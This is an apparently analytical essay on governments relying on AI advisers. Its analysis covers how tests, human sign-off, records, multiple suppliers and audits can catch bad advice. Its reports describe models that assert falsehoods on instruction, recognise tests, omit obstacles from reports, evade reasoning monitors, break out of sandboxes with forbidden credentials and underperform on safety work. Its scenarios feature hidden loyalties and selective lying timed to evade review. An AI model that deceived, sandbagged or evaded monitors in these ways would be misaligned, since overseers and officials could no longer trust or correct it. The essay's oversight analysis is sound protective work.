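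The organisation that installs a model can also influence it through its standing instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. A contractor that built a tool for a ministry could exploit this, for instance by telling the model to assure officials that the tool had no known faults.

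### Why tests may not predict conduct in office

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI reports the same trend in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

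A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If a model gets through 3,000 test conversations without a lie, one can say with 95% confidence that it lies in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations of that kind (3 ÷ 3,000). But if it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, only 300 of the conversations are informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. A department that sends 10,000 requests a month could then receive up to about 100 lies, rather than the 10 implied by the original limit.

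Both limits are far below the 16% at which the politician should have preferred his human adviser. But they are averages, and a model that lied selectively would lie on the questions most relevant to its goals. A model that lied only when a government was about to choose an AI supplier could pass almost any general test. To catch it, testers would have to ask about that choice in a setting that looked real.

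A model can recognise a test without having bad intent. It may have learned what artificial scenarios look like, yet behave the same way in tests and in real work. The obvious way to check is to compare its conduct in the two settings, but this is difficult because nobody knows the right answers in real work in advance.

Small changes in a prompt can alter results even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) found that models answered a well-known political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely instead of picking an option, and when the prompt was reworded. Lucau and Voicu cite a study in which ChatGPT's and Gemini's political orientation shifted with the language of the question. Results from American tests in English may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a Romanian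 minister gets in Romanian.

The answers a user gets also depend on the product around the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where it receives extra safety instructions. A ministry that runs the model in its own software may not have those instructions. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, for example about biology, an older model, Opus 5, replies instead. A health official who asks about a dangerous virus may therefore get advice from a model that her department never assessed.

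Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced version 5 on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed after 84 days, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 after another 69 days. A year-long trial in a ministry would outlast several versions unless the supplier agreed to keep an old one running. The CSIS benchmark and Payne's games used models that have since had several successors.

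Some dispositions seem to persist through these changes. Researchers have found a left-of-centre slant and a tendency to agree with users in models from several companies over several years, so officials can reasonably expect both in the next version. Misconduct in tests has varied much more. In a set of scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out of a restricted computer environment, Mythos 5 used forbidden files or credentials 39% of the time, Mythos 5.1 21% and Mythos 5.2 3.1%. Some of this decline is probably real progress, but Mythos 5.2 was also the model that most often suspected a test, and the figures cannot show how much of the improvement would remain in an office where it had no such suspicion.

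## Whether bad advice would be noticed and corrected

Ministers seldom get quick feedback on the advice they follow, so a government could follow bad advice for years without learning that it was bad. People who fear AI advice and people who want more of it disagree partly about how often officials would catch the mistakes sooner.

### Why results teach slowly

A housing minister who takes bad advice on rent control in 2027 may not see its effect on new flats until 2032. By then interest rates and wages will also have changed, and nobody can observe the same country without the policy. The minister will probably have left the ministry, and the model that advised her will no longer be in use. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, a developer would release and replace more than twenty versions in five years.

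Suppose a ministry follows AI advice that reduces the number of homes built each year by 2%, and that this number normally varies by about 10% from year to year for other reasons. A statistician comparing the years before and after the advice would need about 390 years of data from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the damage. If the ministry instead followed the advice in a random half of 400 councils, and building in each council varied by the same 10%, two years of data would be enough. Governments rarely test policies this way, and they can't do so for decisions about wars or constitutions.

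Officials also never see the results of the options they turned down. If a chatbot leaves the best option off a list, the minister may choose the second best, get a tolerable result, and think more highly of the chatbot.

Facts are easier to check than recommendations, and most of what is known about errors in governments' use of AI comes from factual mistakes.

### A Chinese ship's cargo

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

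An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

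CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many other outlets that carried the story were repeating CNN, so they all count as one source, like the six reports that reached the politician in the LessWrong story.

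If CNN's account is right, human review caught the error, but only at the last moment. The analyst missed it, and so did everyone who read the report and began planning a raid. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to notice, because military readers are used to trusting documents in the standard format. The last check was dependable if planners always return to the original evidence before boarding a foreign ship, but the United States may just have been lucky that one officer was suspicious.

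The error was also the kind that attracts attention. If the chatbot had mistaken nuclear components for farm machinery, nobody would have prepared a raid or had a reason to reread the manifest. Review before a drastic step catches false alarms much better than false reassurance, so a deceptive adviser that understood this would try to keep officials calm.

One of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Some intelligence officials also said the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. These are impressions, and nobody has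 published how many such errors occurred or how many of them reviewers caught.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 123 children, according to FedScoop. AI's role in the strike is much less clear than in the ship case.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Central Command reviewed targets before the operations against Iran, but a further vetting process was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone started it. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign. The sharpest criticism came from Jack Shanahan, a retired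 general who once led Project Maven, the military AI programme whose system the armed forces now rely on.

Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the congressmen who wrote to Trump about his chatbot use, have cited allegations that excessive reliance on AI contributed to the strike. They worded their own request conditionally, asking for answers "if" a chatbot's faulty advice killed the children. The Korea Times notes that Grok has not been shown to have played any role in either this case or the ship case.

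People could have missed the note even in a campaign planned entirely by hand, since armies were hitting schools and hospitals long before they had AI. But AI could have contributed without stating anything false, by producing more targets than people could check. A team with 500 hours for review can spend five hours on each of 100 targets, but only 15 minutes on each of 2,000, and a person would still have signed off on every target. To find out whether this happened at Minab, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the school, how long a person spent on the file, and whether that person's screen showed the note.

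### Human sign-off

Governments and researchers have proposed several safeguards against bad AI advice. Most help with only one of the two dangers.

| Safeguard | Against a deceptive adviser | Against gradual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Weak | Weak |
| Records of prompts and outputs | Mostly helps investigators afterwards | Useful if somebody compares many records |
| Consulting several models | Some help if rival companies trained them | Little help, since models share many slants |
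| Staff who work without AI | Useful if they have their own sources | Strong |
| Independent testing | Finds crude loyalties, may miss subtle ones | Strong once people agree what to measure |
| Buying from several suppliers | Limits the damage from one loyalty | Weak |

Official guidance relies most on human review. Britain's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages", and Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results. AlgorithmWatch, which reviewed these and similar documents, objects that they require officials to review AI output without explaining how to detect a bias that survives fact-checking. The British instructions also assume that the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. An official can technically comply by skimming a brief and approving it. The armed forces seem to have the same problem. According to Hindustan Times'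 *US military AI blunder*, a source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

Sign-off works better when the reviewer has the original evidence and a specific question to answer. The law students who checked default judgments made fewer errors with a tool that cited the relevant documents. In the ship case, requiring someone other than the analyst to read the manifest and confirm what it listed might have stopped the report on the first day.

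Switzerland's AI competence network says that officials must be able to justify any decision they base on generative AI. That is a good standard for facts, but it would not catch a slant. An official can nearly always justify putting new construction first in a brief on rent control, and could have justified the opposite order just as easily.

Departments could at least measure how well sign-off works. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans so that managers know how many the screeners miss. A ministry could plant 50 known errors in draft briefs over a year, including some important omissions, and, before a brief reached a minister, correct any that reviewers had missed. If reviewers caught only 20 of the 50, a signature would be weak evidence that a brief was sound.

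### Records of prompts and outputs

A complete record would have settled most of the argument over "I asked Gemini", because President Lee's critics could have read his question. To be useful in this way, a record has to include the prompt, the answer and what the official did with it, since a label saying only that somebody used AI is of little use to readers who can't tell what to do about it.

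Records are also the only way to find some kinds of bias. As AlgorithmWatch argues, a reviewer who reads one document at a time can't see that many chatbots' answers are converging, so somebody has to compare use across officials. But much official use of chatbots goes undocumented, and governments don't readily release the records they have. In Britain, New Scientist obtained just seven of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts before the government began refusing broader requests.

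In the United States, the dispute is about whether the law already requires such records. Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump on 28 October 2026 that prompts and answers from official White House work "plainly fall within the definition of presidential records", according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. They asked whether the White House keeps conversations held on commercial platforms outside its own records systems, whether suppliers can read the president's prompts or train new models on them, and what rules stop staff from entering classified information. They requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

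The Korea Times reports that an official told Politico the administration preserves all records the law requires it to keep. It is unclear from this whether the administration thinks the law covers chatbots. Raskin and Garcia are in the House minority, so they can ask for a briefing but can't normally compel one.

Their legal argument appears strong. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made a president's official records public property, and a typed question about how Venezuelans would react to a military operation looks like official business. But the act mainly helps historians, because the public normally can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office. For Trump, that means January 2034, far too late to correct a decision about Venezuela.

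Late disclosure might still deter a deceptive AI adviser that was trying to avoid ever being found out, but not one that expected to achieve its aim by 2034.

Different rules cover federal agencies. According to FedScoop, the National Archives says agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on AI in decisions or official business, but it leaves each agency to judge when a use has gone beyond personal convenience. The "high-impact" label has the same weakness. An official who asks for a summary to save herself an afternoon's reading could honestly call that personal convenience, even if everything she knew about the matter when she made her decision came from the summary.

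Strict rules could also backfire if officials turned to AI tools on their own phones. An agency could reduce the temptation by recording prompts automatically in its approved tools and making those tools at least as good as the private ones.

### Several models and several suppliers

Asking a second model to check advice helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

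Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second model's answer would differ from the first's on 94% of the questions the first got wrong. If an official accepted only answers on which both agreed, about 0.7% of the accepted answers would be wrong. But hard questions tend to be hard for every model. If the second model also failed on half of the questions the first got wrong, their answers would differ on only 70% of those questions, and about 3.4% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

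This is still much better than the 10% error rate of one model alone, so a second opinion is worth having on questions of fact. But an official who sees three chatbots agree may wrongly feel almost certain. The study also tested models on questions with right answers and on screening job applications, not on policy advice. Agreement is probably even weaker evidence on matters of emphasis, because Americans judged nearly all of 24 popular models to lean the same way.

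A second model could be more useful for guarding against a secret loyalty, since a rival company's model is unlikely to serve the same chief executive. However, it would need the original documents, because the first model's summary might omit relevant information.

Official advice in Germany and a Cambridge research institute both recommend trying several prompts for the same question. This takes little effort and is a good way to expose sycophancy. If Lee had asked Gemini for the strongest constitutional case against letting the agency's chief attend Cabinet, he would have seen some of his opponents' arguments in advance. Trying several prompts would not expose a bias that stays the same however the question is worded.

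Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single model with a hidden loyalty can control them all. Having several providers also makes it easier to drop one whose model turns out to be unreliable. But products bought from different suppliers may still use the same model, because many products, including Britain's Redbox, run on models from the same few companies. Officials who want variety have to check which model each product uses, both when they buy it and after every update.

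### Staff who work without AI

A department could have some officials do the same work without AI, then compare their papers with the AI-assisted ones. This comparison is the best protection against gradual bias, because it can reveal a slant that no one notices in a single brief.

Governments can find a slant in advice far more easily than they can find its effects. If officials working alone put existing tenants before new construction in 40% of their rent control briefs, and officials using the model did so in 20%, a department would need only about 80 briefs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That comparison would take a few months, whereas the statistician in the earlier housing example needed centuries of results.

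The comparison would show ministers that they had a choice to make, which they could then debate, though it would not show which group was right.

Reading a small sample of the original material would also help. In the earlier consultation example, 500 of the 50,000 replies came from people with private wells, and the software buried them. An official who read 300 replies chosen at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these, and on average would see three. At two minutes each, this would take ten hours. She would still have to recognise that the problem was new.

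Reading a random sample of the original material is one of the few easy checks that could also catch a deceptive adviser. The politician in the LessWrong story was vulnerable because his AI chose which letters he saw. Somebody in his office who read a random sample of his letters might have noticed that real constituents were not angry about the issue. The sample must come from a simple random draw that the AI does not control, and the reader should read the letters themselves, not an AI summary.

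The department has to pay for all this work twice and keep people who can do it without AI. A team whose members last wrote an unaided brief in 2026 would be a poor standard of comparison in 2036. Rotating officials through the unaided team for a few months at a time would maintain the skill among more staff and give younger officials practice they may otherwise never get.

### Testing for slants and hidden loyalties

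Outside testers can find a slant in a model before a ministry uses it. They can ask the model for hundreds of briefs, count how often each consideration comes first or is left out, and publish the results by subject. The main difficulty is agreeing on what to count.

Testers can also check a model for crude loyalty by giving it the same two bids for a contract with the companies' names swapped. It should prefer the same bid whichever company's name is on it. A model that consistently favoured its own maker would fail this test quickly. A more capable model with a hidden aim might recognise the test, as recent models increasingly seem to do, and show favouritism only when the contract is real.

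To find that kind of model, Forethought recommends examining the model itself, its training data and the code that trained it. There is some evidence that this can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not.

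The experiment is encouraging, but it involved only four teams, and they had reason to think there might be something to find. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way developers score answers, which is very different from a planted loyalty to a politician. Forethought warns that detection could be very difficult if an AI company has a large technological lead over the people overseeing it. The fourth team's failure is especially relevant to governments because most agencies that buy a chatbot get no more access than that team had.

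### Rules on neutrality

The US government has tried to deal with bias through its purchasing rules. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model's answers to be accurate and to indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

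The White House budget office followed with guidance that December. It tells agencies to obtain documents such as a supplier's acceptable use rules and its description of the model, and to give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

These rules mostly miss gradual drift because they cover judgments that developers build in on purpose. A model breaks no rule if it puts construction first because its training texts did. The rules also do little about hidden loyalties. The order lets companies meet its disclosure requirements with documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding a model's internal parameters. Agencies will therefore often have no more access than the team that found nothing.

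A government's own neutrality test can remove factual bias from an AI adviser. If a model keeps overstating how many prisoners reoffend, officials can compare its figures with the statistics and tell the supplier to fix them. But a test of emphasis can build in the government's own bias, because it needs a reference answer, and whoever writes that answer decides which considerations should come first. One government might approve only briefs on rent control that begin with construction, while its successor approves only those that begin with tenants, and both would call the result neutral.

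The American order does some of each. The accuracy requirement is sensible whoever is in power. But the order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the Trump administration opposes, and it gives no example from the right. There is also reason to doubt that enforcement is even-handed. FedScoop reported that the civic groups that complained about Grok called its record "patently incompatible" with the administration's own buying requirements, yet several agencies use it.

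A minister can legitimately choose what an AI adviser emphasises if she does so openly. Voters may have elected her to get more homes built, and she can reasonably want briefs that start there. Describing that choice as neutral is harmful because it leaves the opposition with nothing to argue against. A government could avoid this by publishing the questions it uses to test the model and letting the opposition write half of them. Courts, auditors and statistical offices should not have to use a model that a minister has tuned to her own priorities.

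The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a supplier's values rather than party politics. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deadline to roll back safeguards on its model or risk losing a lucrative contract, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT*. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

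The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can limit how soldiers use its model could also, in principle, influence the advice they get from it. But some refusals protect the public. Forethought wants developers to build in rules that stop AI from helping with a coup, and a government that could have any safeguard removed on demand could remove those rules too.

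An open refusal also damages an official's judgement less than a hidden bias does. If a model declines to plan an autonomous weapon, the officer knows and can ask somebody else. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research was harder to deal with because the model appeared to be trying. A contract could therefore require a model to refuse openly and never do a task badly on purpose, whichever tasks the two sides agreed it could refuse.

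The dispute also shows how one safeguard can weaken another. Buying from several companies makes a government less exposed to one company's hidden loyalty, but it also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses an improper order. Engadget lists a reported deal to let the military use SpaceXAI's Grok, struck in the same month as Hegseth's deadline, and partnerships with NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Because having several suppliers does not protect citizens from the state, they also need courts and legislatures that can see what the government asked those suppliers to do.

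### What an audit would have to show

A clean audit can reassure people worried about a misaligned adviser only if the auditors have shown that they can find hidden aims. They would have to test themselves on other models in which someone had secretly planted various loyalties, and publish how many of those loyalties they found, before they examined a ministry's model.

Suppose the politician in the LessWrong story starts with a 10% suspicion that his AI is a selective liar. Auditors who find 75% of planted loyalties, and raise no false alarms, then examine it and find nothing. His suspicion should fall to about 2.7%. Suppose also that a selective liar would certainly lie on the question he faces, and that wrongly trusting the AI would be three times as bad as wrongly trusting his human adviser. His suspicion is then just low enough that he should follow the AI. If the auditors find only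 half of planted loyalties, his suspicion should fall to about 5%, and he should follow the human adviser.

Even the better result would depend on planted loyalties being about as hard to find as real ones, and nobody knows whether they are. The auditors would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and proof that the ministry was using the same model they had examined. They would have to repeat at least part of the work after each update.

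To detect gradual bias, auditors would need to examine the department as well as the model. They would compare papers that officials wrote with and without AI, and check whether the differences carried through to final decisions. They would repeat the comparison after the department switched models. They would publish beforehand how large a difference would count as a problem, since a small shift is easy to explain away afterwards. If they found that ordinary review removed nearly all of the slant, that would be good evidence against gradual drift, at least in that department.

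Supporters of adoption could fairly ask that officials who work without AI take the same tests. If those officials missed 30 of 50 planted errors and officials with AI missed 20, a ban would leave more mistakes in the briefs. The auditors should still report how many errors several officials missed in the same way, since shared mistakes do not cancel out.
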